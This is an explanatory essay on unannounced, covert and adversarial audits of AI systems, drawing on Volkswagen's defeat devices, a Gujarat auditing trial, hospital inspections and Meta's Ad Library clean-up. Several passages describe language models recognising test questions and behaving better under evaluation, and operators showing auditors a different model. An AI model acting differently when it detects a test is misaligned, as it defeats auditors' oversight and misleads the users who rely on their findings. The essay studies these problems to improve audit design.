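# Unannounced and adversarial audits of AI systems and the companies that run them

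## Why a prepared demonstration can mislead an auditor

An AI audit is an outside check on whether an AI system and the company responsible for it meet a standard or live up to the company's claims. Normally, the auditor and the company agree in advance on a date, a version of the system and a list of things to examine, and the company prepares. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Unannounced and adversarial audits reduce that influence because the auditor arrives without notice, poses as a customer, or tries to make the system fail.

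Suppose a city housing office wants an AI assistant to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction. The supplier gives a demonstration in March. The office's auditor brings 300 questions, the assistant answers them all correctly, and the office signs the contract. By June the assistant has wrongly told dozens of tenants that their time to appeal had run out. Somebody may have deceived the auditor, but the assistant could also have given the 300 correct answers without any deception.

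The supplier in this example is the operator, the company or body that builds or runs the audited system. The assistant's habit of getting deadlines wrong is a hidden condition, meaning a fact about a system or its operator that matters to the audit but does not show in what the auditor receives. A staged presentation is a demonstration, data set or test version that the operator prepares for the auditor and that differs from ordinary use, intentionally or not.

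The word "audit" covers two different jobs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet particular requirements. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean an examination of an organisation, including its activities, records, technology and claims. An auditor who did only the first kind of audit for the housing office would not read the supplier's complaint files.

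### Four ways a condition stays hidden

The supplier may have connected the assistant to a large, expensive model for the demonstration and to a small, cheap one for the tenants who use it in June. A milder version of this problem can arise even with the same model, which can behave quite differently after a change to a filter, a new tool, or a new rule about which users' questions go to which model. Brundage and colleagues warn about audits of a staging configuration, the copy of a system on which engineers try things out, when nobody has established that it matches the copy the public uses.

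An assistant may also behave differently in a demonstration because the questions look like test questions. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed diesel cars to behave differently in emissions laboratories, but a language model can learn to treat exam-like questions differently without anyone having written such a rule. Test recognition is common enough to worry about. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that traditional tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaves as intended produced signs of test recognition roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real traffic did.

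The audit may also have looked in the wrong place. For example, all 300 questions might be in English when a third of the tenants write in other languages. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, and a customer who drives in snow on nearly every trip. The same problem arises with whole companies. Developers run many models and variants at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable finding about the best-behaved one can be true and still mislead about the rest. Auditors also tend to examine whatever is easiest to read, often without meaning to.

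The auditor is left with the paperwork. Tenants complained about wrong dates during the supplier's earlier pilot in another city, but the complaint log contains no such complaints. Staff may have taken them by telephone and noted them somewhere else, or someone may have deleted them, and the auditor can't tell which from the log.

Of these problems, only the switched version normally requires a deliberate act by the operator, who may simply want the demonstration to go smoothly. Test recognition, a badly drawn scope and incomplete records can mislead an auditor without any intent by the operator. An audit designed only to catch deliberate deception would therefore miss a good deal, but one that assumes good faith can miss deception. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the two lowest, they expect auditors to catch some honest errors but are much less confident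 about fraud. They include regular unannounced inspections only at the highest level, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

### Surprise, disguise and attack

"Unannounced", "covert" and "adversarial" describe different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An unannounced audit is one whose timing the operator does not know in advance, although the operator may learn of it as soon as the inspector arrives. In a covert test, the auditor looks like an ordinary user, so the operator does not know that a test is under way. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which the tester actively tries to make the system fail. It can be entirely open, with a contract and a timetable agreed with the operator.

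Computer security uses "covert" a little more narrowly. *Covert Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as testing without the knowledge of an organisation's IT staff but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management. An auditor who opens an ordinary account on a public chatbot may have nobody's permission. Security testers also distinguish between hiding a test and not announcing it. The IT Law Wiki notes that covert tests can take place with or without warning, so staff may know that a test is coming some time this month and still not recognise it when it happens.

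Each method works against different kinds of hiding. Surprise leaves the company no time to prepare, which helps prevent it from switching versions of the assistant and perhaps from tidying its records. It does little about an assistant that recognises exam-like questions, because the assistant receives the same text whether or not the audit was announced. Disguising the questions does help there, if they closely resemble what tenants write. Red-teaming finds failures that ordinary questions would take years to reveal, but a system may recognise an attack and behave better than usual because of it. None of these methods will show how the assistant treats tenants who write in Somali if the audit's scope leaves them out.

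### What the auditor can reach

The auditor's level of access also limits what an audit can find. In the terms used by Casper and colleagues, an auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers) and the internal computations that lead to each answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether dormant abilities surface. Grey-box access, which comes in many degrees, gives the auditor some internal information but not all of it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documents, deployment details and the results of the operator's own tests.

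These three kinds of access are usually called levels, though one does not necessarily include another. An auditor can read the supplier's complaint log without questioning the assistant, or inspect the model's internals without learning that a pilot took place. Researchers dispute how much an auditor loses with black-box access alone, but one of its weaknesses bears directly on prepared demonstrations. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. More access does not solve every problem either, because an auditor with full white-box access may still be inspecting the wrong model.

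### What a run of clean tests proves

How much do the 300 correct answers count for? Suppose that a failure occurs with probability p on each test, and that the tests are independent of one another. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in a hundred questions, an auditor has a 63% chance of finding it with 100 tests and a 95% chance with 300.

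An auditor who has seen no failures in n tests needs to ask how high the failure rate p could still be. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean run would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the answer is close to 3/n once n passes about 30, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean tests suggest a failure rate below 1% (0.99% by the exact formula), and 30 clean tests suggest a rate below 10% (9.5%). At this 95% confidence level, if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would occur less than one time in twenty.

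*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces bounds of this type to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and finds that 299 prompts are enough to hold the risk of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough to meet that standard, and a clean result on it puts the upper bound on the harm rate at about 0.57%. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take some 300,000 clean results.

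A 1% upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many errors. If tenants send the housing office 10,000 questions a month, a rate just under 1% produces nearly 100 wrong answers a month, yet is compatible with the perfect result on Tuesday. The trouble in June may have occurred without any trick in the demonstration, because 300 questions were too few to rule out that rate.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use, and a prepared demonstration makes both assumptions doubtful. If 300 questions reword the same 20, they provide little more evidence than the 20 would. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, similarly advises them not to read "no events" as "no effect" before asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long.

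If the operator repairs each failure as it appears and keeps testing, the relevant quantity is the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper bound on that chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. Even so, some types of failure may remain unseen however long the testing lasts. The basic guarantee requires test inputs drawn independently from real use. Their extension allows inputs from another source if the tester knows how the two sources differ, but this helps little with a system that reacts to being tested.

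If the assistant recognises 270 of the 300 questions as test questions (an invented figure) and takes special care over them, only the other 30 answers show how it treats tenants. By the formula, the upper bound then rises from 1% to about 10%. The chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a hundred questions drops from 95% to 26%. The auditor can't see this in the results, because the score is still 300 out of 300.

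The obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Whether that works depends on which questions the auditor adds.

| Tests run | Share recognised | Informative tests | Chance of catching a 1% failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 300 | 90% | 30 | 26% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 30 | 26% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0 | 0% | none |

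Running ten times as many tests restores the original bound if one in ten of the new tests also goes unrecognised. But if the 2,700 added tests are all recognised, the share recognised rises to 99% and the number of informative tests stays at 30. In practice, the auditor does not know which row of the table applies.

Kaur explains why tests that a system recognises add no evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that a test draws a harmful answer from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it draws one from an acceptable system. Then n clean results carry n × |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))| bits of evidence, and each bit doubles or halves the odds that the system is unsafe. If an unsafe system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and an acceptable system passes the same tests, q₁ equals q₀ on those tests. The logarithm is then zero, so clean results provide no evidence, however many tests are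 run.

Srivastava proves a related result for any condition that is rare in tests and common in use. Let ε be the chance that a single test meets the condition, δ the chance that a real use does, and L the extra loss when it occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, an evaluator who draws m random tests and sees only the outputs will misestimate the risk in use by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on average. If the condition appears in one test in a thousand but in half of real uses, and L is 1, the average error after 100 tests is at least about 11 percentage points. This worst case assumes a system that looks exactly like a safe one except when the condition holds. Real systems may imitate a safe one less closely, which would make them easier to detect.

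An auditor learns more by changing the test than by lengthening it. In one of Kaur's comparisons, a red-team campaign draws harm from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign draws no harm, that is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which the unsafe system fails once in a thousand prompts and the acceptable one half as often. The numbers are illustrative, and Kaur does not claim that any published red-teaming method achieves them.

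## Cars, factories and hospitals: what surprise and independence changed

The best measurements of what an audit's design can change come from three cases outside AI: Volkswagen's diesel cars, a randomised trial of factory auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, and a study of deaths in American hospitals during surprise inspections. Volkswagen's engine software recognised the official laboratory test and kept emissions low while it lasted, so repeating that test would never have exposed the cars, and it took a different kind of test, on ordinary roads, to do so. All three cases involved a quantity that an outsider could measure independently, which AI audits often lack.

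### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

In US emissions certification, technicians drive a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published pattern of speeds, while instruments sample the exhaust. A car on rollers doesn't need steering, and Intelex's *How Ignoring the Voice of the Customer (VoC) Reduces Customer Safety*, a blog post from a software vendor, lists the motionless steering wheel among the signals that Volkswagen's software used to detect a test. In its September 2015 notice of violation to Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also listed speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully when the signals matched the test and made them less effective in other conditions.

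The road tests began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted on-road figures for European diesel engines sold in the United States. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the West Virginia University engineers who ran the tests, date the first contact to November 2012. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

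*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments that sampled their exhaust on the road. The cars were driven on five Californian routes covering motorway, city streets and mountain roads. They had already done several thousand miles, and a scan of their engine computers found no faults. Two of them were also tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

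| Car | Pollution control | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | Nitrogen oxides on the rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | a trap that stores nitrogen oxides and periodically breaks them down | 15 to 35 | about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | a catalyst with urea injection | 5 to 20 | a little over a third of the limit |
| C (another maker) | a catalyst with urea injection | at or below 1, but about 10 on hilly rural roads | not tested |

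By these figures, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much nitrogen oxide per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory.

Some of the difference could have had an innocent cause. Driving uphill raises a diesel's emissions, and car C exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain route. Car A also emitted 19% to 90% more while it burned soot out of its particulate filter, and Thompson and colleagues suspected that this process interfered with the trap. But a 90% increase less than doubles emissions, and car A exceeded the limit at least fifteenfold. The road trips also began with the engine warm, whereas the laboratory cycle includes a cold start. Because cold engines emit more, this should have made the road figures lower than the laboratory ones.

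Testing cars outside the laboratory was not enough by itself to expose excess emissions. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the emissions limit. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour, so an auditor who tested it only under those conditions would have passed it.

The engineers had only black-box access to the cars and did not need the code. They found the discrepancy by comparing two sets of measurements of the same car, one from the official test and one from ordinary driving. The comparison could not show the cause, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. The road results did not clearly break a rule, either. Dan Carder, one of the engineers, pointed out in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry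 and regulatory challenges* (2017) that the United States had no on-road emissions standard for light vehicles.

Volkswagen took more than a year to admit what had caused the anomaly, and it did so only under pressure from regulators. According to slides from West Virginia University (2019), the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and the Californian board "carried the torch". Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. The board tested updated cars in 2015 and still found too much nitrogen oxide. The board and the EPA then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until somebody explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to recognise the test. The road measurements gave the regulators grounds to keep asking, but Volkswagen probably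 answered because it risked losing the next year's sales.

Europe has since added a road test to its approval process. A European Commission working group was already preparing such a test before the scandal, and its members included nearly all the suppliers of European data for ICCT (2014), which pooled 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass the road test with portable instruments on board, although at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Because traffic varies, the test has no exact pattern of speeds for software to match. The test takes place in ordinary driving conditions, but it doesn't surprise the maker, who knows which car is carrying the instruments.

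### Who hires the auditor in Gujarat

Volkswagen deceived its regulators, but in Gujarat the auditors themselves supplied the false figures. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm that they choose and pay themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

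As safeguards, the scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system changed four things together:

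- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but the visits themselves came unannounced.
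- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors arranged the original audits in advance in both groups, so a plant could switch on its filters or run its boiler lightly for the day.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings were false passes.

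Plants could have caused part of that gap by cleaning up for the announced visit and relaxing afterwards, which would give an honest auditor a low reading and the re-checker a high one. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But this explanation fits poorly with the crowding of readings just under the limit, because a temporary clean-up would be unlikely to put so many different plants in the same narrow band. It also does not easily explain the difference between the two groups, since both had advance notice.

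Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement came at least partly from firms changing how they reported, rather than from recruiting more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were less willing to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, while re-checks found 14% there.

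The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with a standard error of 0.10. That difference matters because pollution varied enormously between plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water will remove from a river, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre in the re-checks, against a legal limit of 30.

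Water pollution accounts for most of the average reduction, and the estimate for air pollution is small and indistinguishable from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also increase the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings under the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes violations. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading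 was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Pay for accuracy may have contributed. Just as it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so anything else that changed for those plants at that moment could have caused the same jump. The re-checks also seem to have had some effect of their own. Audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at their old-system plants, presumably because they now thought a re-check possible there.

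Higher pay alone is a weak explanation. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income either way, yet reported differently depending on which rules applied. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Re-checks give auditors little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins them next year's contract, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, so anyone who copied only the central pool, for example, could not count on anything like the 80%.

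Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of the package at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. With two years of data, they also could not tell whether re-checkers and auditors would eventually start to collude. In every audit market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### When the inspectors come to the hospital

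The re-checks in Gujarat lasted only long enough to take some samples, but when an inspection goes on for days, the people being inspected soon find out about it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrives without notice every 18 to 36 months and stays for about a week. A hospital can lose its accreditation if the result is bad.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether patients fare differently in that week. They used records from 1,984 hospitals, covering 2008 to 2012, for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Because hospitals do not choose the inspection date, the two groups of patients should be alike, and they were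 alike in age, sex and reasons for admission.

Of the patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted in inspection weeks. After adjusting for the remaining differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues found a gap of 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That amounts to about 290 fewer deaths among all patients admitted in inspection weeks, with an interval from about 25 to 540. To check this, they shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

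The death rate fell more at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%, an adjusted difference of 0.38 percentage points (0.03 to 0.74) and a relative fall of 5.9%. In *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the research, Miller suggests that these hospitals have more staff and resources and traditionally prepare intensively for accreditation.

Nobody has shown what the staff did differently. Rates of *Clostridium difficile* infection, which inspectors' attention to hygiene might reduce, did not change significantly, and neither did length of stay. Barnett compared the effect to traffic slowing down when drivers see a police car. Jena told Miller that the disruption of an inspection could just as well have made patients worse off. AcademyHealth cautions that the effect is small, the data cover only Medicare patients, and the study is observational, so the random-looking dates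 make a causal reading more likely but don't prove it. The confidence interval also nearly touches zero, which makes this weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. Still, the timing suggests that the inspectors made a difference, because Barnett and colleagues reported that deaths fell at the start of the inspection week and returned to their earlier level when it ended.

If attention during the visit does save lives, patients benefit, but inspectors get a less reliable picture of how the hospital runs in the other hundred or so weeks. Their presence changes what they are trying to observe.

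Hospitals can learn of an unannounced inspection shortly before the inspectors arrive. *JCAHO, unannounced*, a trade-press article, describes how this happened in early 2006 with inspections by the Joint Commission, then known as JCAHO. At 7 a.m. Eastern time on the day of a visit, the commission posted a notice and the inspectors' biographies on a website for hospitals. The inspectors arrived at 8 a.m. local time, so hospitals further west had up to four hours' warning. One hospital had a supervisor check the site at 5 a.m. every day and telephone a colleague at 5:01. According to *When you go through an unannounced survey will you sink or soar*, a hospital in Fort Worth paged its managers on the morning of its inspection and had a last-minute checklist ready for its surgery department.

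By the afternoon, the inspectors are watching people who know about the inspection. If the hospital had no warning, inspectors can still see how staff behave without preparation in the first hours. They can also check records made before anybody knew the date. A nurse who is unusually careful on Tuesday cannot improve Monday's notes without falsifying them. Barnett and colleagues also relied on such records, and could detect the change only because the admissions and deaths of the surrounding weeks were already on file.

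### What carries over to software

An auditor of the housing office's assistant could copy the Volkswagen road test almost exactly by asking it the 300 questions from the March demonstration again in June, through an ordinary tenant's account, and comparing the answers. The supplier would not have to hand over any code. The road tests cost about $69,000, but asking a chatbot 300 questions costs very little, and the auditor can repeat the test every week from another city. A covert test can also go on for months, because no inspector has to arrive in person and reveal the audit on the first morning.

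A difference between the two conditions can have an innocent explanation. Car C did badly on hills without anyone suggesting fraud. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so an assistant can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong five minutes later. The auditor has to repeat the questions under both conditions, enough times to know how much the answers vary anyway, before drawing conclusions from a difference.

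Software differs most from cars and hospitals in how quickly it can be changed. A car normally keeps its engine software until a garage updates it, and after Volkswagen's recall the Californian board had plenty of updated cars to test. The assistant's supplier can swap one model for another in seconds, perhaps only for an account that looks suspicious, and then swap it back. An hour's warning is ample for a supplier, whereas a hospital can do only so much in that time. The auditor would therefore learn little about the live model from an unannounced visit to the supplier's offices. The auditor might still obtain the complaint log and the record of which version ran on which day, if they copy them before anyone edits them.

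Results from software also generalise less easily than results from cars. Cars that leave a factory with the same engine and software should behave much alike, though Thompson and colleagues still limited their claims to their three cars. An AI assistant may send different tenants' questions to different models, so a clean result from one account on one day may be no evidence about other tenants or the following week.

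The Gujarat re-checks depended on engineers being able to return to the same factory outlet ten days after the audit and measure the same pollutant by the same method. An AI supplier may have replaced the audited version by then. A re-check of an AI audit would need the supplier to keep that version available, or at least a complete record of the original questions and answers. The re-checker would also need a way to confirm that the version was the same.

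Paying auditors from a central pool should carry over more directly, because the conflict of interest does not depend on the technology. The Gujarat figures don't show how large the effect would be. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and a field with three or four qualified firms would leave little to randomise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend a lot of time learning a client's business, as in financial auditing. This probably applies to AI companies too, though an auditor who stays for years also has more time to become friendly with the client.

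## Meta's Ad Library and the 2020 Facebook study: operators who know where the auditor looks

Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from the steering wheel and the air pressure. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could detect one more easily because Japanese regulators were testing it by searching its own Ad Library. Meta opened the library, a public database of the advertisements on both platforms, in 2018 as a transparency tool.

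### How the searches came up clean

The December 2025 Reuters article *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* described internal Meta documents about the library. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about a flood of scam advertisements, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified ones could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. According to one document, the regulators were using library searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams.

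Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads in the Ad Library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. They wrote in internal documents that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, they recorded fewer than 100 scam ads in a week of searching, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, though it is unclear whether the cleaner search results influenced that decision. The ministry concerned declined to comment.

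Meta added the tactic to what the documents call a "general global playbook", which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff built a list of keywords that regulators might search for.

Managers also proposed removing keyword search from the library, but Meta kept the feature for fear of how regulators would react. The company made two smaller changes. Searches now show only active ads by default, which hides ads that Meta has already blocked. Meta's systems also re-check every ad that turns up in a new search, to catch scams that the filters missed.

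Both changes have ordinary justifications, but they make the library harder to use for measurement. A regulator who ran the same search before and after the new default would probably find fewer scams afterward, even if nothing else on the platform had changed. And if each search triggers a re-check of the ads it finds, a second search for the same words is likely to show fewer scams than the first.

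### Why both accounts can be true

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading because Meta also removed them from its platforms, so fewer scams in the search results meant fewer scams for users. He said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year, and he disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

This reply deserves weight. Staff deleted the ads for everyone, whereas a supplier could give the auditor a better model than its customers. Each deletion therefore protected people who might have lost money. The fall in user reports is a different kind of evidence, since people report scams they see in their feeds, whatever regulators are searching for. According to the Nexa Center's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits*, Stone had earlier said that Meta removed more than 134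 million pieces of scam advertising in part of 2025, far more than anyone could find by repeating a few searches.

The figure for user reports is global, however, so it doesn't show what happened in Japan. Reports could also fall because people give up reporting, or because the scams become more convincing. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* gave an internal Meta estimate of 15 billion scam ads shown to users per day. That number counts showings worldwide, and one ad can have millions of them, so it isn't directly comparable with the fewer than 100 ads found in Japan. Still, an estimate that large makes it hard to believe that the searches were representative.

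Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". He and Stone can both be right about the facts, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a platform carries 100,000 live ads in some country, and 5,000 of them are scams. A regulator writes down 80 search terms that tend to attract scams. It picks 40 at random for its regular checks and keeps the other 40 secret. Searching for each set of terms returns 2,000 ads, 400 of them scams, with no overlap between the two sets of ads. The platform's staff learn the 40 terms in regular use, run the searches themselves, delete 390 of the 400 scams and change nothing else.

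| Where the regulator looks | Scams before the clean-up | Scams after the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 known terms | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 10 of 1,610 (0.6%) |
| The 40 fresh terms | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| All live ads | 5,000 of 100,000 (5%) | 4,610 of 99,610 (4.6%) |

The operator can truthfully claim to have removed 390 scams from the whole platform. This cut the scam rate in the regulator's usual searches by 97%, but the number of scams on the platform by about 8%. The known terms were a rough guide to whether scams were rising or falling, but since the clean-up they measure little except how thoroughly staff searched for them.

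The regulator can use the fresh terms to detect the problem because it split the list at random. If it had thought up new terms later, the operator could object that they attract more scams than the old ones. After a random split, the two sets should differ only by chance, so a large gap means that something has affected the known terms in particular. A general improvement in the operator's fraud filters would have lowered the rate in both sets.

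Real results would be harder to interpret than the table. After deleting an ad, the operator may close the advertiser's account, which would remove some scams from the fresh terms too. One gang may place hundreds of near-identical ads under a single keyword, so the regulator should compare results term by term instead of treating every ad as independent evidence. Scammers also notice which words get their ads deleted and may switch to others, so a gap between the sets does not prove that the operator was targeting the regulator.

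A search term stops being fresh after its first use, because the operator can see the search. The regulator therefore has to hold back enough terms for future checks and save the results of each first search. It could also use cryptography to hide which terms it is searching for. Even then, fresh terms don't measure the scam rate for the whole platform. In the example, the rate is 20% for the fresh terms but just under 5% for the platform, because the regulator chose words that attract scams.

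Leaked documents, not an audit, revealed the Japanese case. An auditor who had only the search box would have seen the same improvement that the legislator praised. Comparing those results with results for new search terms might have exposed the gap. But showing that staff were deliberately copying the regulators' searches required internal records, which an auditor can read only with outside-the-box access.

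By the end of 2025, several authorities were asking for some of those records or taking other action over scam ads. The European Commission had sent Meta a formal request for information, and Singapore's government had asked for a formal explanation. In December, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing earlier Reuters reporting and alleging that the company knowingly exposed users to fraud. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations.

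### A Facebook experiment with a moving comparison group

An operator can also distort an audit while trying to do something useful. Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and that the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. Meta did not pay them, according to its own *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). But Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, says in Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) that Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though he also calls the studies rigorous and carefully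 checked.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which tested the algorithm that decides which posts people see. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users consented to take part. The researchers randomly gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest with the usual algorithm. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

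On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in their political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed this as evidence that the company's algorithms had "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs", according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre.

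The "usual algorithm" behind the comparison group's feed changed in the middle of the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed, largely to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published paper did not report these changes.

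To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta data set, which records how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles. They classified more than a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, and compared views over the year around the experiment. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

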